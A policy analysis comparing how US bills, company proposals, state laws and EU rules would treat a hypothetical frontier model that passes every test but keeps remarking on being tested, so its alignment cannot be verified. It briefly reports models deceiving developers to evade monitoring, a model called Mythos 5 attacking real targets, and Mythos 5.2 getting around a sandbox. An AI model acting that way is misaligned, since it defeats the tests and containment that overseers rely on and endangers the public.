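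*p* < *B* / *L*

The bill does not tell verifiers to measure everything in money, but doing so shows how much the answer depends on the size of the catastrophe. Suppose that a model's expected benefits are worth $200 billion:

| Loss from the catastrophe | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, about the least property damage the bill counts | No limit: the benefits would outweigh even a certain loss |
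| $10 trillion | 2% |
| $80 quadrillion (eight billion lives at $10 million each) | 1 in 400,000 |

Greenblatt's 0.25% limit is eight times stricter than the limit for a $10 trillion loss, but a thousand times too lax for the death of everyone alive. The definition sets no maximum risk, so a model expected to bring twice the benefits could be allowed twice the risk.

A verifier would also need a value for *p*, which the evidence about the test-case model cannot supply. Someone who initially put the chance of misalignment at 20% could still put it anywhere from 0.19% to 19% after seeing that evidence. The verifier would then have to estimate how likely a misaligned model was to cause a catastrophe.

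### What a verifier could do

Verifiers would see far more than the public, because a developer would have to give them unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. They would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. They would have seven days to report new information that overturned an earlier favourable finding.

A verifier could therefore tell the government that it could not establish whether the test-case model was aligned, and could recommend that the developer hold the model back. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether this was adequate. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or not filing the required responses, but not for falling short of acceptable mitigation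 or rejecting a verifier's advice. The Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory, which might close part of this gap, but the bill leaves the content of those rules open.

To license a verifier, the Under Secretary must find that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. If no known method can establish whether a highly capable model is aligned, an official who took those words literally could not license anyone to assess such a model. A developer's duty to hire a verifier starts only once a licensed verifier has room for clients. The licensing cliff would then block verifiers instead of developers, and companies could keep releasing models without a verifier.

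The Under Secretary would more likely read "ensure" loosely and license verifiers who used the best available methods. The bill also requires officials to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. If officials applied this rule strictly, verifiers could lose their licences just as models became able to recognise their tests.

### When the government could suspend a model

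The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order takes effect when the company receives it, and a violation costs up to $10 million a day.

In urgent cases the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without first giving the company notice or a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the Secretary "shall bear the burden" of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.

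If the company waits until the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis, and it lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time. Keeping a model off the market for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals.

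Whether a lack of proof that a model is aligned could justify an order depends partly on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a chance of harm. A broad reading would let the Secretary act now if a model had a material chance of causing a catastrophe in three years' time, because the risk already exists. A narrow reading would require the catastrophe itself to be close.

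The rest of the bill favours the narrow reading. It calls these measures emergency orders, and it requires verifiers to alert the Secretary within 72 hours if a model falls short of acceptable mitigation "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". Those words would be unnecessary if every model that fell short already posed an imminent risk.

On the narrow reading, the Secretary almost certainly could not suspend the test-case model just because there is no proof that it is safe. The model has passed every test, and nothing suggests that it is about to attack anyone. To justify a suspension, the Secretary would have to present the lack of evidence for safety as evidence of danger.

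The broad reading gives the Secretary a better argument. Experts agree that the model could cause a catastrophe, and its remarks make the test record unreliable. The bill requires "adequate evidence", without specifying that harm must be more likely than not. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so the order could stand even if the judge disagreed with the Secretary's estimate of the risk. The company could still ask where that estimate came from. If it started from an assumed 20% chance of misalignment, the order would have a weak factual basis.

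Such an order would also be hard to end. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and an order issued for lack of proof would naturally require that proof. Because the company could not provide it, the Secretary might keep renewing the order every 90 days, in effect placing a moratorium on that one model.

The Secretary could more easily justify a narrower order that applied only to certain users or lasted only until the company added certain safeguards. Such an order might bar public release of the test-case model but let the company run it in a sealed data centre. The Secretary would still have to find an imminent risk, but could base that finding on weak safeguards, which evaluators can test, instead of on the model's goals.

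The answer would change if there were evidence that the test-case model had misbehaved, for example by attacking real targets as Mythos 5 did, because the Secretary would then have facts to cite. The bill is therefore much better suited to a model that has done something alarming than to one that has behaved perfectly but whose goals nobody can check.

### A compute threshold that can only rise

The Secretary's power applies only to models above a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Under Secretary can raise but not lower. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware when setting the threshold. Better algorithms let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

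Jared Kaplan's statement of 4 December 2026 suggests that the threshold may already be too high. He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If the test-case model were one of them, the Secretary could not suspend it under this bill, even with proof that it was about to cause a catastrophe.

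This comparison works only if Kaplan and the bill count the same computation. The bill counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. The models fall outside the bill if Kaplan's figures include all of that, but some could be covered if the figures include only pretraining. For example, a model that used 6 × 10^25 operations in pretraining would cross the threshold if reinforcement learning used more than another 4 × 10^25.

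Even on the bill's own count, the threshold would cover fewer dangerous models over time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would be just as dangerous in 2028 but would need only about 3.3 × 10^25, a third of the threshold.

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill in the U.S. Senate avoids this problem by defining frontier models by what they can do. It covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The test-case model would qualify however its developer had trained it. But somebody has to test a model to know whether the law applies, whereas a developer can usually estimate how much computation training will use before it starts.

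### What the companies proposed

Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026 that called for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft gave the government a much narrower power to block releases. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's main terms.

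The draft uses nearly the same definition of serious harm as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, and the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. The Commerce Department could block a model only if it went to a federal judge and won. No other agency could suspend the model.

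Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the test-case model first and defend the decision at a hearing afterward. If the case later reached a court, the standard of review would be lenient toward the Secretary. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to win in court before it could block the model. The model could be in use while the judge considered the evidence, and evidence that doesn't settle whether a model is aligned would be unlikely to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent.

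The evaluators would also be weaker. They would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves, which the journalist Shakeel Hashim objected to. The AI company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

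Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough". That change would not affect the need to go to court. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that a highly capable model is safe. This draft would instead require the government to make a strong argument that the model is dangerous.

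OpenAI's framework, also from June, puts more weight on testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI did not finish the evaluation by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup of the framework, concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every release.

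The test-case model could be released whether or not evaluators meet the deadline. If they finish in time, they might report that they could not tell whether the model was aligned, and the developer could still release it. They are more likely to miss the deadline with a model like this one, because ambiguous results call for more tests. The developer would have little reason to help them finish early.

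### The White House and Congress

The executive order of 2 June 2026 requires even less of a developer. It makes reviews voluntary and disclaims licensing, and nothing in it would stop the developer of the test-case model from skipping a review or releasing the model after a bad one. However, the government ordered two Anthropic models offline the same month.

A second order and an industry agreement followed on 29 September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight at six companies, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

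On 3 December the companies and the administration set deadlines for four of the agreement's goals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and they have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor might well notice that the test-case model kept remarking on its tests. But the agreement is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company could release the model over an auditor's objections.

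The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar considered going further in talks in September, according to a Reuters account summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have had a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked certain models it judged unsafe, and a company that disagreed could have gone to federal court.

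Under that plan the company would have had to sue, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to. Officials might also have had more freedom to block the test-case model, because "unsafe" is broader than "imminent". But the senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 11 September they disagreed about how far the bill should go. At the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that a bipartisan bill might not appear before the November election. By early October, Senator Maria Cantwell had issued her own framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that any federal law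 should replace the state laws.

By December members of Congress were proposing stronger rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still relies on independent verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards.
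- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

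The MONITOR Act is a licensing law, so inconclusive evidence could keep the test-case model off the market. Hashim thinks it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That view is hard to reconcile with a non-binding agreement and an executive order that disclaims licensing.

Under the SAFE AI Act, whether the test-case model passed would depend on the standards. It would fail if they required proof of alignment, but might pass if they set out a list of required tests instead. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improved, and require the company to keep meaningful human oversight of its research.

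### State bans on "unreasonable risk"

Legislators in California and New York proposed a rule stricter than disclosure but less strict than licensing. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, without requiring officials to approve each model. Neither state's ban is in force.

As introduced in February 2024, California's SB 1047 exempted a developer from most of its duties if the developer determined that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, with a margin for later improvements. The test-case model could never have qualified. Legislators later dropped this exemption, and the version they passed that August instead barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or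 at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A different threshold would have met his objection without removing the ban. The same weakness later appeared in the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

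New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, prohibiting large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's newer law, SB 53. The amended act no longer contains the ban. From January 2027, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

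It isn't clear that either ban would have stopped the test-case model. The state's attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable, so the burden of proof would still have been on the government. The attorney general could have argued that it is unreasonable to release a model that could kill thousands of people when nobody can check its goals. The developer could have replied that the model had passed every known test. A court might have agreed with either side, though the threat of a lawsuit might have made the developer more cautious.

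SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the decision to release a model to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and report what it found about catastrophic risk each time it releases a model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. The developer of the test-case model could release it and still meet these requirements by accurately describing the doubts about its tests.

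SB 53 also requires developers to report certain safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The FRONTIER Act copies this exception, which makes sense because testers deliberately create such situations. But the exception also means a regulator might not receive an incident report about the clearest warning sign before a release.

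Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could expose a company that misdescribed its test results or ignored its own framework. But it would not show whether the test-case model was aligned, because the auditor would have the same evidence as everyone else.

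A federal law could override these state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate model development. This ban could have displaced all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that the ban would have expired after three years.

The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override of state laws to disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, though the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* still names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, criticises the bill for overriding these laws and for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. Without those protections, an employee could be fired for reporting a dangerous model to the Under Secretary.

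The July wording would also have stopped states from requiring outside approval before a release. A simple state ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk might still have been allowed, because it is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reports. This distinction may no longer matter, since none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

### The European and British approaches

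The European Union's rules come closer to a duty not to release. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks include loss of control and help with weapons and cyberattacks.

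The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define measurable levels of risk in terms of the model's capabilities, and may also use the model's propensities and estimates of the risk. It must leave a safety margin for the limits of its assessments and for uncertainty about how well its safeguards work.

The test-case model has no obvious margin of this kind, because the argument for releasing it is that it is trustworthy, not that it is too weak to be dangerous. A cautious company might decide that it could not show an adequate margin and hold the model back. Another company could define its criteria mainly by capabilities and safeguards and conclude that the risk was acceptable.

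The European Commission can question that conclusion. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a model and call for further safeguards if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Where necessary, it can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company if it refuses. The test-case model would probably reach the market before the Commission intervened, and the Commission would then need reasons to act against it. A model's repeated remarks about being tested might support a demand for more evidence, but they would be weak grounds for a recall.

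In July 2024, the British government proposed placing legal requirements on companies that develop the most powerful models. The proposal did not specify whether a regulator could block a release or whether the developer would have to show that its model was safe.

| Rule | Status | What would happen to the test-case model | Who would have to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Since revised | Release allowed; the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model for imminent catastrophic risk if it exceeded 10^26 operations | The Commerce Secretary |
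| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | Under revision | Release allowed unless a court found a foreseeable and imminent risk | The Commerce Department, in court |
| OpenAI's framework, June 2026 | Proposal | Release allowed after an evaluation or a missed deadline | Nobody: the evaluator could not block it |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Release allowed, with or without a review | Nobody |
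| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Stalled, no published text | Officials might block it as unsafe | Not settled; the company could challenge a block in court |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Depends on government standards | Not settled until officials write the standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | No release without approval | The developer |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Release illegal if the risk was unreasonable | The state attorney general, in court |
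| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Release allowed with disclosure | Nobody |
| California SB 53 | In force | Release allowed with disclosure | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Audits from 2028, which could not establish whether the model was aligned | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Release allowed if the developer determines that the risk is acceptable | The developer, by its own criteria; the Commission, if it wants to intervene |

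## Why a regulator might refuse approval or lower the standard

Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, a government official would have to decide whether to approve the test-case model. The official might approve a misaligned model or keep a good one from people who could use it. Medicines regulators face a similar choice with every new drug, and political scientists and economists have studied how they make it.

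### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can approve a dangerous product or refuse a safe one. Officials who regulate medicines have a reason to be too cautious, because the public mostly notices dangerous approvals. If a patient's liver fails after they take a new drug, journalists can ask who approved it, but a patient who dies while a good drug is under review may never learn that the drug existed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals and none, as far as he could find, about a failure to approve.

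An AI regulator might instead face pressure to approve, because a refusal would be very public. The developer of a leading model has investors, business customers and millions of users waiting for it. After officials kept models from Anthropic and OpenAI off the market in the summer of 2026, the Cato Institute complained that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

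A wrong approval would usually go unnoticed. Suppose an authority approves ten models, each with an independent 2.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.975^10, or 78%. If none did, the officials would seem to have judged well, although they had run a 22% risk of catastrophe. Drug regulators get better feedback, because thousands of patients take each drug and a common side effect soon shows up in the data.

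A disaster could suddenly reverse the pressure. John Thornhill's column *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) warns of a furious public backlash and regulatory overreaction. NDTV reports that, according to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one company's chief executive told him privately that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because it would get governments to regulate. An authority might therefore be too lenient before a disaster and too strict afterwards, even towards models quite unlike the one that failed.

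### What approval needs in order to work

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell describe approval regulation as the power to make a company test its product, combined with the power to keep the product off the market if the results are not good enough. Each power strengthens the other, because a company that needs good results to enter the market has to run the tests as the regulator wants. Fines give a weaker incentive. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak point out in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that rich technology companies often budget for fines every year.

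The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would collect for itself, so the company runs more tests. This works only if more tests can meet the demand, and another thousand clean results would do little to meet it for the test-case model. Its developer may do better to spend the testing money on lobbying for a different standard.

Drug approval also depends on conditions that took decades to develop. Officials can identify the product, a particular molecule, and they know which companies are working on it and when a trial takes place. They also know most of what can go wrong. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for so long that they have standard ways to measure it and estimate its probability.

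Advanced AI meets few of these conditions. A customer can change a model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to new tools, so officials would have to decide when a modified model counted as a new product. Governments could probably detect the huge computing facilities that developers use to train leading models, but cheaper methods might let smaller organisations train dangerous models unnoticed. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacle may be the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They compare AI tests to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

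Drug regulators sometimes approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. An AI regulator could similarly use honeypot scores as a substitute for the outcome it cares about. But cancer researchers can check whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer, whereas there is no record of AI catastrophes to check honeypot scores against.

A regulator can also approve a product on condition that the company does further studies later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. An AI developer that promised to prove alignment after release might be just as slow, and the model would be in use in the meantime.

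Refusal also achieves less for AI than for medicines. A drug is unlikely to hurt anyone once it has been rejected, but thieves could still copy a rejected model from the company's computers, and the company could keep using it unless the law also required a licence for internal use. An official might reasonably worry that refusal would give up the model's benefits without removing much of the danger.

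Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell hope that lighter rules for AI will teach regulators what stricter ones would need, but acknowledge that a severe enough catastrophe could be hard to recover from. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that advocates approval for advanced models, lists seven preparations needed to make it work.

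### How the limit can rise without new evidence

An honest official could lower the standard without changing its wording, as a simple calculation shows. On the simplest reading of the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks, approval is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe, is below *B* / *L*, the benefit of release divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If *B* is $500 billion and *L* is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, *p* must be below 0.5%.

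The officials may also believe that a foreign rival is about to release a similar model. Let *q* be the chance that, where the applicant's model would cause the catastrophe, the rival's model would cause the same loss anyway. Approval then adds an expected loss of only *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, and it pays when

*p* < *B* / ((1 − *q*)*L*)

If *q* is 0.8, the loss that this approval adds falls to a fifth and the limit rises to 2.5%.

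| Chance that a rival would cause the same loss anyway (*q*) | Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

The authority now accepts five times as much risk, although the law still requires the benefits to outweigh the risks and nobody has learned anything new about the model. If a model had Greenblatt's 3% chance of scheming, and a scheming model would certainly cause the full loss, the authority would refuse it with *q* at 0.8 and approve it at 0.84. The applicant has an interest in a high figure, and no alignment test can show which figure is right, because *q* depends on how close the rivals are and how careful they would be.

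The calculation takes the rival's decision as fixed, although the rival may be reasoning in the same way. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to approve one model, each model has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe, and *q* is 0.8 for both. Each authority approves because its own model adds a benefit of $500 billion and an expected loss of only $400 billion. But the chance that at least one model causes the catastrophe is 2.4%, so together the two countries accept an expected loss of $2.4 trillion for benefits of $1 trillion, and both would be better off if both refused.

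In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies describe a similar trap, in which each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. If a refusal made a rival more likely to refuse too, it would prevent much more harm than the formula accounts for.

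The formula also treats extinction as a loss that people could earn back, as they could a year's lost output. Valuing all eight billion lives at $10 million each lowers the limit to 1 in 160,000 without a rival, and to 1 in 32,000 with *q* at 0.8, but does not fully account for extinction being permanent.

The value of waiting is missing too. Suppose *p* is 0.4% and there is no rival. Immediate approval passes the test and has an expected net benefit of $100 billion. A year's delay would cost $50 billion of the benefit, but researchers might use the year to develop a way to detect half of all misaligned models. That would reduce the remaining risk to 0.2% and raise the expected net benefit to about $250 billion. If the research failed, the expected net benefit would be $50 billion. Waiting is therefore better if the research has more than a 25% chance of success.

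After several years of failed research, the authority might conclude that the chance of success was below 25%. It would then have no reason to keep waiting, and would approve the model because safety research had made so little progress.

### Whether a halt would be the right result

Some people think development should stop if nobody can show that it is safe. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told US senators that "the onus should be on developers" to prove a system's safety to regulators before releasing it. He conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement, and suggested starting with proof that a system will not do some obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. Mythos 5 would have failed that requirement because it attacked real targets. The test-case model has not done anything like that, but its developer would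 still have to prove that it won't.

Companies reply that they do not know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so governments should not impose one. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unofficial write-up of a January webinar, quotes Russell as answering that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations". He compared AI companies to an airline that breeds giant birds to carry passengers and cannot guarantee anything because it does not know how the birds work. He suggested that if today's method of building models cannot support the necessary guarantees, it may be the wrong method.

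Russell would set the limit for human extinction at perhaps one chance in 100 million per year. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a system meets this limit would take about 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Engineers can estimate very small risks for aircraft and reactors by analysing how the parts might fail, but AI developers do not understand the parts of their systems well enough to do the same. A fixed limit like Russell's would also stay the same however reckless the applicant's rivals were.

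In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), Russell objected that a new aircraft may enter service only once it is certified, even if that takes more than a year. He added that humanity has the right to stop developing a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous, whatever investors have already spent on it.

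On 30 November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes companies can build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project, for which he writes, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If that is right, a regulator that kept to a strict standard would have to refuse applications throughout that time.

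Critics of licensing, such as Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that it would protect big companies from competition or let other countries take the lead in AI. In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, Thierer and Neil Chilson argue against requiring approval before sale.

Research on approval gives some support to the worry about big companies. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few companies, because officials can watch all of them. They also expect small developers to struggle with the paperwork. A halt to approvals would leave approved models on sale while keeping out newcomers with better ones. But it would also block the established companies' next models, which may be worth far more to them than the old ones.

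The argument about rivals depends on how long a halt would last. Lifland thinks the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he wants, so he puts great weight on an international agreement. Russell calls the argument about China misplaced because he thinks China may already have the strictest AI regulation in the world. Strict rules in one country do not always drive an industry abroad permanently. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation but later moved towards it.

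Opponents of licensing often prefer to let people sue a company that causes harm. Carpenter and Ezell reply that many industries are subject to both lawsuits and approval requirements. The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak deterrent when the potential loss is $100 trillion, because no company could pay that much.

Other people expect governments to give way. Greenblatt, for example, doubted that governments would force companies to pause in the near term. According to InternetUA, President Trump has dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as fake and argued that legal limits would help China. Officials who answered to a president with those views would find it hard to refuse a model for years on the grounds that nobody could prove it was safe.

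A legislature could make both outcomes less likely by requiring evidence that a developer can produce. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, proposes criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, but would base the certification on containment, including kill switches and human permission before a model is rewritten. Inspectors can test a kill switch without knowing the model's goals. However, a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe might be able to get around the switch, as Mythos 5.2 got around the AI Security Institute's weakest sandbox.

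### What opinion polls can predict

An authority might find it easier to refuse a model if the public supported a halt, and a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, suggests that the public would support one. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 American adults surveyed online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that defined it as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and that mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks.

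The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that 64% thought nobody should develop such AI until it is proven safe. As Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* explains, this includes 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. The other 34% would allow development only after confirmation that people can control the AI and make it safe, which is the rule a strict licensing authority would apply.

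Just under two-thirds of the sample also supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI is safe. But respondents could support several policies at once, and regulating AI "like software" was more popular than the pause, although software companies rarely need approval before they release a product. Two-thirds thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and two-thirds thought the risk of losing control was a good reason not to, so at least a third must have given both answers. Sixty-seven percent expected somebody to develop it anyway.

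Other polls have found similar caution, but the figures depend on the wording. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. With a more detailed version of the question, 72% still preferred to slow it, but the share who preferred to speed it up rose to 15%. In the AIMS survey itself, just under half thought development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine, and 19% were uncertain.

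In a January 2022 poll cited by AI Now Institute, 52% of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025, and its director concluded that they were wary of government regulation but more wary of AI without constraints.

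*Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a more recent University of Wisconsin survey from July, asked about expectations instead of licensing. It found that 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes. Yet more people thought this use would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%).

These results are consistent enough to suggest that the public would at first sympathize with a politician who proposed an approval rule. They are a poor guide to whether the public would support a particular refusal. The poll questions were about a future technology and didn't mention any downside to waiting, whereas a regulator would be refusing a specific product that people could otherwise use for work or medical research. A company that stood to lose billions would also fight harder than voters with a mild preference for caution.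 Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, when polls already showed that majorities wanted to slow AI down.

Opinion might also change as people come to rely on AI. Daily users were among the groups in the Bryson Gillette poll most likely to support unrestricted development, at 39%, but that may be because people who already like AI use it more. A more useful poll would ask whether the government should keep blocking a model that has passed every test but that nobody can prove is safe, when a foreign company is selling a similar one.

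## Approval rules in other industries that worked as bans

In several industries, approval rules have halted new products for years because no applicant could meet the standard or because officials would not decide. This happened to nuclear plants in California, metal mines in Wisconsin and genetically modified crops in the European Union. US regulators refused nearly every flavoured e-cigarette, but shops kept selling them. These are selected cases, so they cannot show how often a strict approval rule becomes a ban. Some of the people behind these rules also wanted to block the product, whereas a legislature might pass an AI standard that nobody could meet even though it wanted approvals to continue.

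### Nuclear plants in California

In 1976 California passed laws on nuclear power shortly before a vote on Proposition 15, which would have barred licences for new nuclear plants until there was public proof of an effective way to dispose of radioactive waste. Most utilities supported the laws because they hoped to defeat the proposition, according to San Diego State University's guide to the archive of an abandoned plant, *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*. Voters rejected the proposition, but the laws had much the same effect.

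The main provision bars new plants until the state's Energy Commission finds that there is "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" and that the federal government has approved it. The disposal must be permanent, so keeping spent fuel in pools beside the reactor does not count. The legislature can overturn the commission's finding. The law, as reproduced by LegalFix, exempts two reactors at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre that were already under way. All four started up between 1983 and 1986, the last of them ten years after the state had in effect banned new reactors, according to the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020).

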